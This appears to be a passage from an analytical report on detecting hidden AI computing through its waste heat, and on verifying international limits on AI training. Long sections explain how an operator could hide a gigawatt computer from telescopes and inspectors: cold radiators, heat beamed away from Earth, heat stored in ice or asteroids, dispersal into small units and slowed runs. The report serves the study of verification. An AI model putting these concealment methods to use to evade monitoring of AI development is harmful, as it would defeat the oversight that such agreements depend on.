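| JWST, 1.5 arcseconds from Alpha Centauri A | 3.5 mJy | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20 billion times |
| JWST, too close to Proxima to separate | 35 mJy | 2 × 10²⁰ | 200 billion times |
| WISE, around a star 200 parsecs away | 1 mJy | 2 × 10²³ | 200 trillion times |

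Humanity's heat falls far below all of these thresholds. With JWST's sensitivity and no glare, an observer could detect this heat (2 × 10¹³ watts at 300 K) from at most about 0.2 light-years away, a twentieth of the distance to Proxima. The observer would also have to distinguish it from the Earth's natural heat, which is about 6,000 times as strong.

Radio signals carry much farther. Sheikh and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away today's instruments could detect today's human technology. The radar beams astronomers have used to study asteroids and planets had the longest range, about a thousand times that of the best signal outside the radio spectrum. But anyone hiding a computer would have no reason to transmit such a beam.

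The planned Extremely Large Telescope in Chile will have a 39-meter mirror and an instrument called METIS that observes between 3 and 13 micrometers. At 10 micrometers, METIS should distinguish details of about 0.05 arcseconds, six times finer than JWST's limit. It could therefore reveal machines much closer to the nearest stars than JWST could, although the warm atmosphere above the telescope will keep it from detecting the faintest ones.

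For wide searches, Zackrisson and colleagues mention two space telescopes proposed for the 2030s. PRIMA could survey about a quarter of the sky at 24 to 45 micrometers, where swarms near 100 K are brightest, blurring images by about 5 arcseconds, compared with WISE's 12. It would separate a galaxy like the one near G from its star, but not those near D and E. GREX-PLUS would be sharper, at 1 to 2 arcseconds, but would observe at 5 to 8 micrometers, where the stars still supplied most of the light in both cases JWST observed. Zackrisson and colleagues also recommend checking for shifted infrared positions early in a search, though that would have missed the galaxy behind D.

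## How a project in space could hide its heat

A gigawatt computer is visible across much of the solar system only if its operator does nothing to conceal it. The operator can't destroy the heat, but can choose how cold the radiator is, where it points, when the heat leaves and how many machines the heat is divided among. If a reactor supplies the power, its own waste heat raises the total to hide from 1 GW to about 3.3 GW, and the area or mass needed to hide it grows by the same factor. Solar panels are harder to hide because they have to face the Sun, and from most places beyond the Earth's orbit that means facing the Earth's telescopes too.

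### The argument over stealth in space

Science-fiction readers and hobbyists have argued for years about whether a spacecraft could hide. The common view is that it couldn't, because it is warm against a cold sky and has nothing to hide behind. MetaFilter's *Applying Nicoll's Law* (2013) discusses this view. Its title refers to a joke that any thread explaining why stealth in space is impossible will soon fill with schemes for achieving it.

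Studies of satellites mostly support the common view. In *Infrared Monitoring of Nuclear Power in Space*, Hafemeister (1989) examined whether a ban on reactors in Earth orbit could be verified. He calculated that a US Air Force telescope on Maui, with a one-second exposure, could detect the SP-100 from roughly 700,000 kilometers away. The SP-100 was a planned reactor that would shed 2.4 MW at about 800 K. More recently, in *Remotely Monitoring the Activity of Satellites from Thermal Infrared Imaging*, Caddy, Catsamas and colleagues found more than 300 satellites and rocket bodies that had crossed WISE's images by accident. They estimated one satellite's temperature from its infrared light, and the result agreed with the operator's sensors well enough to show that a heater was on. They write that satellites "cannot hide their entire thermal infrared signature", and they list onboard computing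 among the activities that change it.

Skeptics argue that a detection range means little if no telescope is looking in the right direction. The MetaFilter discussion began with the fact that radio telescopes can still pick up Voyager 1's 22-watt transmitter at the edge of the solar system. One participant objected that Voyager's dish aims the signal at the Earth, and that the same 22 watts would be much harder to find if spread in all directions. In Physics Forums' *How far could we detect a rocket in space?*, a skeptic cited a meteor that arrived unseen from the direction of the Sun. Another participant noted that the meteor gave off little heat before it hit the atmosphere, which makes it a poor comparison for a computer.

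*stealth in space is possible iv* (2016), a post on ToughSF, a blog about realistic science fiction, treats stealth as a matter of degree, which seems right. Most of the debate about stealth in space concerns warships, which have to fire their engines and approach an enemy. A computer can stay in one place and never has to go near a telescope, but it has to shed far more heat than a small ship, for months.

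### Colder radiators

A colder radiator gives off the same total heat at longer wavelengths, where fewer telescopes can detect it, but it must be larger. At 30 K each square meter radiates only 0.046 watts, a ten-thousandth as much as at 300 K, so radiating 1 GW would need 2.2 × 10¹⁰ square meters, a square almost 150 kilometers on a side. Panels that radiate from both faces would need half that area.

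The table shows what happens to the light, again assuming that it spreads equally in all directions.

| Radiator temperature | Surface needed for 1 GW | Peak wavelength | Flux density at 15 micrometers from 1 AU | Flux density at 100 micrometers from 1 AU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 2.2 km² | 9.7 micrometers | 12 mJy | 1.6 mJy |
| 100 K | 180 km² | 29 micrometers | 1.6 mJy | 24 mJy |
| 50 K | 2,800 km² | 58 micrometers | 0.0017 mJy | 75 mJy |
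| 30 K | 22,000 km² | 97 micrometers | 4 × 10⁻⁸ mJy | 80 mJy |

At 15 micrometers, the wavelength of the JWST asteroid search, cooling the radiator from 300 K to 50 K would reduce the detection range from 90 AU to about 1.1 AU. But at 100 micrometers, a 30 K radiator would be about 50 times as bright as the 300 K one, and a survey sensitive to 1 mJy would detect it from 9 AU away.

No such survey is running. JWST observes at wavelengths up to 28.5 micrometers, and ALMA, a group of radio dishes in Chile, starts at about 320, according to Mynavi News' *遠赤外線で「見えない宇宙」を見る NASAの新宇宙望遠鏡「PRIMA」* (2026). Europe's Herschel telescope observed in this gap from 2009 to 2013. In September 2026 NASA selected PRIMA to fill most of it, and aims to launch the telescope in 2033 for five years of observations. PRIMA has entered preliminary design and still has to pass a review before construction. Space.com's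 2024 article *2 space telescope designs will battle it out* gives its range as 24 to 261 micrometers and says it would be 100 times as sensitive as Herschel. A cold radiator would therefore be fairly safe from new observations until at least 2033, and for longer if PRIMA never looked at it.

Keeping the radiator cold is difficult near the Sun. Sunlight at 1 AU delivers about 30,000 times as much power per square meter as a 30 K surface gives off. The operator could turn the panels edge-on, but the Sun looks half a degree wide, so each face would still catch about 1.3 watts per square meter. That alone would keep a black panel at about 70 K. A sunshield like JWST's would help, but it would reflect sunlight or warm up itself. The sunlight reaching an edge-on panel's faces falls with the cube of distance, because the Sun looks both dimmer and smaller. At 5 AU, it would add about a quarter to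 the heat the panel has to radiate, and at 30 AU practically nothing.

The cold radiator might partly make up for its drawbacks by letting the project turn waste heat back into electricity. Heat flows from a chip at 330 K to a radiator at 30 K without a pump, and an ideal engine placed between them could convert 91% of it. Computers that use 1 GW would then need only 91 MW from outside, and the radiator would shrink to about 2,000 square kilometers. Real engines would recover less. Nested shells offer the same advantage to a star-powered computer with ordinary chips.

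ToughSF's *permanent and perfect stealth in space* (2018) describes a spacecraft that would shed 10 kilowatts at 30 K through 69,000 kilometers of hollow plastic wire weighing 26 tons. Scaling the design up to 1 GW would take 2.6 million tons of wire, long enough to reach from the Sun to well beyond Neptune. By ToughSF's calculation, a 10-meter telescope could detect the 10-kilowatt version from only about 25,000 kilometers away. At 1 GW, that distance would grow to 8 million kilometers.

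That range is probably much too short. ToughSF assumes one-second exposures and argues that astronomers can't subtract the glow of the sky without losing the spacecraft as well. In fact they do this routinely. Hafemeister describes telescopes that switch rapidly between a target and the sky next to it, and can measure a signal a millionth as strong as the background. Burdanov and colleagues' asteroid search also showed that astronomers can add up long exposures of an object even if they don't know how it is moving. (ToughSF's formula makes an error in the other direction too, by multiplying the target's light by the area of the mirror but not the background's.)

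A cold sheet 100 kilometers wide would block the light of stars as it passed in front of them. Reflected sunlight could also reveal it, unless the sheet stayed edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth.

The same approach could help hide a star-powered computer. A complete sphere at 30 K around the Sun would have a radius of about 170 AU and be invisible to WISE. But at a distance of 100 parsecs, its flux density would be about 70 Jy at 100 micrometers, so a far-infrared survey could easily detect it.

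### Pointing the heat away

An operator who knows where the telescopes are could send the heat in another direction. A flat blackbody of area A that radiates only into a cone with half-angle θ gives off

P = AσT⁴ sin²θ

For a cone with a half-angle θ of 10°, sin²θ is 0.030, so the radiator needs 33 times as much area. At 300 K, shedding 1 GW would take 72 square kilometers instead of 2.2. The cone would cover only 0.8% of the sky as seen from the machine, and observers outside it would receive none of this heat. An observer looking straight into the cone would find the machine about 130 times as bright as if it radiated equally in all directions, and could detect it from more than 11 times as far away.

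Mirrors and lenses can't remove the need for more area. Suppose a device squeezed all the heat from a 300 K radiator into the 10° cone without making the opening any larger. The beam would be 33 times as intense as the light from a 300 K surface. A black plate filling the beam, with mirrors that let it radiate only back along the same cone, would have to reach about 720 K before it lost heat as fast as it gained it. Heat would flow from a cold object to a hot one without any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. As Wright describes it, narrowing the range of directions reduces the number of ways a blackbody's light can leave, and the number of photons falls in the same proportion.

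A laser can make a much narrower beam, but its light carries almost no entropy, so it can't remove the entropy in waste heat. A heat pump would cut the area to about 5 square kilometers by raising the radiator to 720 K, but even an ideal pump would more than double the total heat.

Hiding only from telescopes near the Earth would be far easier. JWST observes from about 1.5 million kilometers away, as NEO Surveyor and PRIMA will. From 30 AU, the Earth never appears more than 2° from the Sun, so a machine there could use an ordinary flat radiator facing away from both, with insulation on its back. It would need neither a narrow cone nor extra radiating surface. To stay below JWST's limit at 15 micrometers, it would have to keep the heat escaping toward the Earth below about 0.11 GW, or 3% of the 3.3 GW from a reactor-powered machine. From the Earth it would look like a small, cold object less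 than 2 kilometers wide. This may be the most practical way to hide a gigawatt in the solar system, though the equipment would probably take years to get there.

Observers can counter a project that directs its heat away from them by observing from other places. Hafemeister considered a General Atomics design for a small reactor, called a "radiator in a waste basket", that would shed its heat into a cone 90° across. He expected satellites in higher orbits to fly through the beam sooner or later. He also expected the design to make the satellite look about ten times as large, which would be obvious in visible light, and noted that the reactor's gamma rays would still escape in all directions.

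These checks work best in Earth orbit, where many satellites pass close to one another. Farther out, a verifier would need to send telescopes. It would need about 90, placed in random directions from the machine, for a 50% chance that at least one was inside a 10° cone of waste heat. DampOctopus (2020), a commenter on the blog Naval Gazing, also concluded that defenders would need many sensor drones, or luck, to cross such a beam, but his estimate left out radar, reflected sunlight and stars dimming as the ship passed in front of them. An outward-facing flat radiator would be easier to detect, because a single telescope well beyond it on the same side of the Sun could see its heat.

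The American spy satellite Misty shows how stealth can fail when people watch from unexpected places. According to accounts collected on MetaFilter, it used a balloon that reflected dark sky to hide it from the ground. Its owners left a decoy in its old orbit and claimed that the satellite had blown up. Ted Molczan, a Canadian hobbyist, identified it after amateurs spotted an object that wasn't in the public catalog. He believes its designers planned for Soviet observers but not for amateurs, and that its operators later programmed it to hide from places where skilled amateurs live.

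Coatings might hide heat from telescopes on the ground. The Debrief's *Stealth Satellites?* reports that Qiang Li's team at Zhejiang University has developed infrared camouflage intended to hide satellites from sensors on Earth. At 300 K, a blackbody emits about 26% of its heat between 8 and 12 micrometers, where the atmosphere is transparent. A surface that emitted nothing in that range would need about 36% more area to shed the same heat at other wavelengths. Telescopes in space could still detect the heat at those wavelengths.

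### Storing heat in ice or rock

A machine could store its heat in something cold instead of radiating it at once. Ice is useful because each kilogram absorbs 334,000 joules as it melts, without getting warmer. A 1 GW machine would release 3.2 × 10¹⁶ joules in a year, enough to melt about 10¹¹ kilograms of ice, or a cube 470 meters on a side. No one could launch that much from Earth, so the operator would have to use an icy asteroid or comet.

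Storing heat is more practical for short bursts. Hafemeister calculated that hiding the heat from a 100 MW pulsed reactor running for 100 seconds would take about 300 tons of ice. The 290-day training run on 100,000 H100s would release much less heat than a year at one gigawatt, but it would still melt 10 million tons of ice. More efficient hardware could make storage realistic. If chips reached the efficiency in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the same run would melt only about 48,000 tons.

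Hydrogen absorbs more heat per kilogram. ToughSF's *the hydrogen steamer stealth spaceship* (2016) proposes using it to keep a ship's outer surface cold while the inside stays at a normal temperature. Frozen hydrogen absorbs about 450 kilojoules per kilogram as it turns to gas, and another 14 for every degree it warms. Seven million tons heated to 300 K could absorb a gigawatt for a year, although the ship would have to release the gas. The proposal was for a spacecraft that produces a few tens of kilowatts and hides for a limited time.

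An asteroid has far more mass than an operator would need. Spread evenly through a rocky asteroid 10 kilometers wide, a gigawatt-year of heat would warm it by only about 0.04 K. But the heat would not spread evenly without help. The time it takes to travel a distance L through rock is roughly

t ≈ L²/κ

where κ, the thermal diffusivity, is about 10⁻⁶ square meters per second for solid rock. In a year the heat would move about 6 meters. To travel 5 kilometers, from the center of the asteroid to its surface, it would need about 800,000 years.

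The operator would therefore have to pipe the heat into the rock. If the rock could warm by 100 K, storing a gigawatt-year of heat would take about 0.2 cubic kilometers of rock, and boreholes 10 meters apart would need a total length of about 2,000 kilometers. Slow conduction would also help hide the heat, since heat stored a kilometer down would take tens of thousands of years to reach the surface.

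The operator might do better to spread the heat over the asteroid's surface and let it radiate. A dark asteroid 10 kilometers wide at 2.5 AU already absorbs about 17 GW of sunlight and gives it off as heat. Another gigawatt would raise its total heat by 6% and its average temperature by 2 or 3 K. Astronomers usually know an asteroid's size only to within 10 to 20%, so they could easily overlook the difference. However, the pipes would have to cover more than 300 square kilometers.

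Either plan would leave traces. Drilling could throw dust into space, and the tunnels and pipes would leave warm patches on the surface. From Earth, though, the asteroid's own glow would hide a patch giving off a megawatt, so the verifier would probably have to send a spacecraft to look for it. An operator could disguise the cargo it launched, but the launches themselves would be very hard to hide. Hafemeister wrote in 1989 that American satellites in geosynchronous orbit could already detect and locate the 100 MW exhaust plumes of large missiles.

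### Many small machines

An operator could also split the computer into units too faint for a survey to detect. If a machine that gives off one gigawatt were split into 10,000 units of 100 kilowatts each, each unit would be visible from only a hundredth as far away. NEO Surveyor could detect one only within 6 to 10 million kilometers, far too short a range to reach the asteroid belt. Even JWST's asteroid search would reliably detect one only out to about 0.9 AU.

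Dispersal works only if the operator keeps the units away from the telescope. If they were scattered at random across a flat region that included the Earth's orbit, the expected number within range would be the same as before, because there would be 10,000 times as many units, each visible over a ten-thousandth of the area. Each would look like a small rock, but once the verifier had identified one, it would know what the others looked like.

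Spreading out the computing would slow some jobs more than others. Light takes 8.3 minutes to travel 1 AU, so two units that far apart would wait nearly 17 minutes for a reply. In a 290-day training run, they could complete only about 25,000 exchanges if each had to wait for the previous one. A hidden project would need training methods in which each unit works alone for long periods before sharing its results. Training runs spread over several sites on Earth face far shorter delays. The delays would matter much less for running many copies of a finished model on separate tasks.

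Each unit would also need its own power supply, radiator, pointing system and laser link. The operator would lose the savings of one large plant and would have no easy way to repair a broken unit. Placing the units close together would solve the communication problem, but a telescope would then detect their combined heat as one source.

A telescope can't separate the satellites in a swarm around a distant star and measures only their total heat. To stay hidden, an operator there has to keep that total small or make it look natural. Present searches are so insensitive at that distance that a total small enough to go undetected can still be millions of times humanity's power use.

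The obvious disguise is dust, since natural debris disks can emit up to about 1% of a star's light. A swarm that intercepted 0.1% of a Sun-like star's light would use about 4 × 10²³ watts, and its heat would fall well within that range. Its smooth spectrum might still reveal it if astronomers expected to see the features of silicate dust. The operator could add real dust by grinding up an asteroid, but the asteroid would have to be about 190 kilometers wide for grains 10 micrometers in radius to match the surface area of a swarm at 1 AU. The dust would also emit heat and increase the infrared excess, so it would help only by giving astronomers a natural explanation for that excess.

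### Waiting and slowing down

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggested in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that advanced civilizations might be hard to find because they are waiting for the universe to cool. This is the aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. The Landauer bound falls with temperature, and the background radiation of space is cooling as the universe expands. After about 1.4 trillion years, the radiation should level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, roughly 10³⁰ times colder than today. A civilization that saved its energy until then could use it to erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits.

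The hypothesis works only if some civilizations matured long before humanity, took control of large regions, kept the peace internally and defended what they held. They must also care about the distant future almost as much as the present. Sandberg and colleagues argue that such patience is plausible for a civilization that has removed most threats to its survival and can pause its own minds, so that the wait feels like an instant. In their account, the civilization would be hard to see because it would be using very little energy, not because it was hiding on purpose.

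Bennett and colleagues replied that there is no reason to wait yet. A computer can get rid of its entropy without the background radiation, because the universe is full of objects at different temperatures. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power erasures now and put the entropy into the cold one.

Waiting would pay only after a civilization had used up all such differences. Suppose everything it owned had reached a single temperature T_R, with total heat capacity C, and the sky was at a lower temperature T. The number of bits it could then erase is

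N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

If T_R is 300 K, waiting for the sky to cool from 2.7 K to 1.35 K roughly doubles N. Bennett and colleagues suggest that even then, the civilization could instead wall off part of the background radiation in a large container and use it as one more cold object, for as long as it could find matter to build the walls. They admit that their model leaves out much of the physics of an expanding universe, which might undermine both sides of the argument.

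Their reply seems to remove the main reason for a civilization to stay quiet today, though there could be other reasons. A project that wants an answer within years would also gain little by waiting for a colder sky, because the background radiation takes on the order of ten billion years to halve in temperature. A ten-year wait would improve efficiency by less than one part in a billion.

Waiting for better chips is much more useful, since at the present rate of improvement a delay of 2.7 years would halve the heat from the same computation. But if an operator wants a forbidden capability before rivals develop it, or before an agreement ends, each year of delay makes the capability less useful to the operator.

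Running slowly has the same drawback. To avoid detection by NEO Surveyor from 1 AU away, a 300 K machine would have to give off less than about 23 to 60 MW of heat, depending on the direction. A job that takes a year at 1 GW would take 17 to 43 years on the same hardware. If there were a 10% chance each year that an informant, a stray observation or a chip audit exposed the project, it would have about a one-in-six chance of staying secret for 17 years.

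## What a heat signal proves about computation

Suppose a verifier finds an undeclared building or spacecraft that gives off 130 MW, as much as the 100,000 H100s in the earlier example. Before accusing anyone, the verifier has to work out how much power the operator uses, how much computing that power supports and what the computers are doing. The verifier can estimate only the power use from the heat alone, and on Earth that estimate is not very accurate.

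### From heat to operations

In a vacuum, a machine that runs steadily radiates as much power as it uses. On Earth, moving air and evaporating water carry away most of the heat, so a thermal image shows that equipment is warm but doesn't measure how much heat it gives off. Epoch AI's *Methodology* instead estimates a site's capacity from the type of cooling and the number of units and fans. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers use only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average because of idle time and maintenance.

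Cooling and other equipment raise a facility's power 20 to 50% above what its computers draw. A site with a capacity of 130 MW therefore has about 87 to 108 MW for computers, and how much computing this supports depends on how new the chips are. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, or 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by late 2028, or about 2,290 per megawatt. The verifier's 130 MW site could therefore have between 73,000 and 248,000 H100-equivalents.

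Even a correct chip count would leave the number of operations uncertain. Scher and Thiergart give 40% of peak speed as plausible for training and 20% for inference (running a finished model). Over 290 days, 73,000 H100-equivalents at 20% would perform 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and 248,000 at 40% would perform 2.5 × 10²⁷. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* both prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁷ operations, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. The verifier couldn't tell from power alone whether the site had exceeded that limit, even if its computers had done nothing but train one model.

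The heat from a dangerous project also shrinks with time. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that AI chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. Together these trends would cut the power needed almost fivefold a year. A project that needs 130 MW today would need 27 MW in a year and 6 MW in two years, if it could get the newest chips.

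### A smelter, a bitcoin mine and an AI cluster

Many industrial plants use as much power as a large data center. The Institute for Progress compares 100 MW with the power an electric arc furnace needs to melt 150 tons of steel. A verifier could therefore confuse an aluminum smelter, a bitcoin mine and an AI cluster if each drew 130 MW.

Roughly half the smelter's electricity becomes chemical energy in the metal, so the smelter gives off only about 65 MW of heat. A verifier who assumed that heat equals power would underestimate its electricity use by half. At about 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, the smelter also makes some 240 tons of aluminum a day from nearly twice that weight of ore concentrate, and satellites can detect the trains or ships that carry this material.

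The bitcoin mine, like the AI cluster, turns nearly all its electricity into heat. SatVu calls the mine a "flagship data centre" in the announcement of its thermal image from Texas. But mining chips perform one fixed calculation and can't train a model. A verifier who converted the mine's power into H100-equivalents would credit it with roughly 100,000 chips' worth of AI computing when it had none.

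Both conversions would be roughly right for the AI cluster, but the verifier still wouldn't know whether the cluster was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions with a permitted one.

The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* says that large AI sites generally have distinctive thermal signatures. That is plausible when the comparison is with a warehouse, but the commentary also notes that smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts of power. All three kinds of site run around the clock, so a steady load doesn't distinguish them.

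The layout of the cooling equipment is a better clue, since a smelter doesn't need rows of chillers. It is less useful for telling AI clusters from other data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that these other centers used more than 80% of the industry's power. AI chips may need different cooling, but they expect that a state could hide the difference fairly easily.

Inspectors could settle the matter by going inside and looking at the chips. Bitcoin miners could also prove their case without letting anyone in. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can check mining output quickly and with near certainty, so a mine would only have to show that its output matched its power use. Most other computing has no such check. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether the operator's story makes sense, for example when an AI company claims to have spent $1 billion on weather simulations.

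Sensors close to the chips can reveal more than a satellite can. Researchers have used power draw and data traffic to classify what chips are doing, though not against an operator who was trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could slow a training run to make it look like inference, doubling its length in their example. They propose letting inspectors see the code briefly, so that they can record how each permitted job behaves and check for departures later. A thermal satellite could not do this, because the cooling water smooths out rapid changes in the chips' power before any heat leaves the building. If the site has 1,000 tons of cooling water, its full 130 MW takes about half a minute to warm the water by 1 °C.

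### Judging nuclear sites from thermal images

Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024) describes an exercise in which professional imagery analysts and students studied nuclear sites by combining thermal images with ordinary satellite photographs and open-source research. The work began around the launch of SatVu's HotSat-1 in 2023. The group concluded that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was probably operating.

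This supports using heat to check a site that analysts already know about. It provides little evidence that heat can find unknown ones, and Stanford HAI's description gives no error rate or number of sites. A search would have to be largely automatic, because commercial satellites photograph millions of square kilometers a day in high resolution, while one analyst can review about 100. A single pass over a country the size of China would take one analyst about 96,000 working days. In 2024, according to Stanford HAI, no automatic method could determine whether a suspected site was making weapons.

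### False alarms

An automatic search for a rare target needs a very low false-alarm rate. Suppose there is one hidden project among a million warm objects, and a test wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The verifier will get about 100 false alarms, so even if the test always catches the real project, any flagged object has only about a 1% chance of being it.

More generally, if a share p of the objects are hidden projects, and the test flags a share s of the real ones and a share f of the innocent ones, the chance that a flagged object is real is

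sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

A second test can greatly improve the odds. The table assumes that each test catches 90% of real projects, and that the second and third tests each wrongly flag 1% of other objects.

| Tests passed | Expected false alarms | Chance of still having the real project | Chance that a flagged object is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Two | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Three | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

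Each added test increases the chance of discarding the real project. The calculation also assumes that the tests make unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes are often related. If 50 of the 100 false alarms were bitcoin mines, checking for a steady load would remove almost none of them, however well that check worked on ordinary buildings. A second thermal image wouldn't remove them either. The verifier needs a measurement that fails for different reasons. For example, JWST's sharper images showed that the heat of two apparent Dyson spheres was coming from galaxies.

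The number of false alarms matters because inspections are scarce. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and both governments knew that inspectors could also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. At three to seven inspections a year, checking 100 suspicious sites would take 14 to 33 years, but a good second screening test would leave only a couple of sites to inspect.

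Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not figures from technical experts. Opponents of the test ban could always point out that a large underground cavity might muffle an explosion, and opponents of an AI agreement could similarly point out that cooling a data center with river water might hide its heat.

### How old the evidence is

Infrared light shows a machine as it was when the light left. The table compares the light's travel time with a 290-day training run and lists roughly how long a spacecraft would take to get there. The spacecraft times for the asteroid belt and Neptune are those of NASA's Dawn and Voyager 2. The last spacecraft time assumes a probe traveling at a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any yet built.

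| Location | Age of the light | Share of the run already over | Time to visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.3 seconds | Practically none | 3 days |
| Asteroid belt, 2 AU away | 17 minutes | 0.004% | 4 years |
| Neptune | 4.2 hours | 0.06% | 12 years |
| Proxima Centauri | 4.2 years | All of it | 42 years |

Within the solar system, the light's travel time hardly matters because confirming the signal takes much longer. Because of clouds, a Landsat satellite might need about 145 days, half the length of the run, to capture three clear images of a site on Earth. JWST might establish within weeks that an object near Neptune was unnaturally warm, if astronomers gave the observation priority. But in the asteroid belt, warmth alone may not be conclusive, and measuring how sunlight pushes an object off course could take a year, so the run might end before the verifier was sure.

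Daley says a system provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. If a 290-day run took place at Proxima's distance, its first light would reach Earth more than three years after the run ended, and a reply could not arrive there until at least 8.5 years after the run began.

This is less alarming for people on Earth because the finished model can't travel faster than light. If its operator transmitted it to Earth, it would arrive at least 290 days after the first heat from the run. An observer who was watching would have that much warning at any distance, but too little time to stop the project at its source.

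### Heat compared with other means of verification

Baker and colleagues describe six main layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They rate satellite images, including infrared ones, among 15 lower-ranked supplements because each is very limited in scope or can clearly be evaded. But evasion can also expose a project. For example, an operator who hides a data center underwater may have to hire a specialist company, and an employee there may reveal the project.

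Large AI projects have involved many people, which helps a verifier. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that a secret project could employ fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips largely because training can be distributed. A state could spread 100,000 H100s over 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, and data centers below 10 MW are hard to recognize from orbit. They think a determined state would do this even if it made the training run 30% more expensive. The power supply might not reveal the sites either, since the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more of electricity. By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor data center construction.

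Harack and colleagues also favor checks on the chips, with the cooperation of the state that owns them. They think satellites can track the broad pattern of a country's investment in computing and power, but that outside observation reveals little about the computations themselves. That limitation makes thermal monitoring easier for states to accept, because a thermal image reveals far fewer secrets than an inspector could learn inside the building. Daley cautions that analysts who combine power use with hiring, publications and supply records may still learn a good deal about a rival's plans.

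Some forbidden work may need very little power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers an agreement that bans research into better AI algorithms as well as large training runs. It cites a study which found that, for around half of the innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10²¹ operations. Eight H100 chips with their supporting equipment give off about 10 kilowatts of heat. At 40% of peak speed, they could do that much work in less than four days, so an experiment could begin and end between two passes of a satellite.

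Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. He adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. Of the 28 measures he lists, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects, and he calls undetected data centers the hardest problem.

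There is more disagreement about how small a dangerous project can be than about what infrared images can show. Heat is valuable evidence if such a project needs 100,000 chips in one place, but not if it can run at 20 scattered sites or on a single server.

### Which arguments carry over to space

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. Some, such as satellites, need little or no cooperation from the suspected country. Others need its permission, and the rest depend on rules about the chips.

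Remote observation carries over best to deep space, because no country can stop another country's telescopes from observing it. Heat is also stronger evidence of hidden computing there, because nobody runs a smelter or a bitcoin mine in the asteroid belt. Once astronomers had shown that a 130 MW source there was artificial, it would have few innocent explanations. A source in Earth orbit would have many more, because permitted AI computers would also operate there.

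Chip tracking would also work for computing in space, as long as the chips come from Earth. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not make leading AI chips today, and a factory in space would be even harder to build. A hidden project elsewhere in the solar system would therefore need chips from known suppliers and a rocket to carry them. Inspectors could count the chips before launch and question the people who built the machine, who would still be on Earth.

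Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that prove their location by answering signals from servers around the world, where the response time limits how far away each chip can be. A chip on the Moon would take at least about 2.6 seconds to answer, so it couldn't pass for one in a Texas warehouse unless someone had stolen its secret key. Inspectors who wanted to examine a machine after launch would still face the travel times in the table.

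Scher's point about small experiments applies in space too, but an operator with eight chips has no reason to leave Earth.

None of the other methods would work on a project that makes its own chips off Earth, or on one around another star. A verifier would have only the heat and any other light or radio signals the machine gave off, and without chips to examine, could hardly estimate how much computing the power supported. A swarm that radiated 4 × 10²³ watts could perform about 6 × 10³⁵ operations a second with H100s, or more than 10⁴¹ at the Landauer bound if each operation required 1,000 erasures. It could also perform none if it housed people instead of computers.
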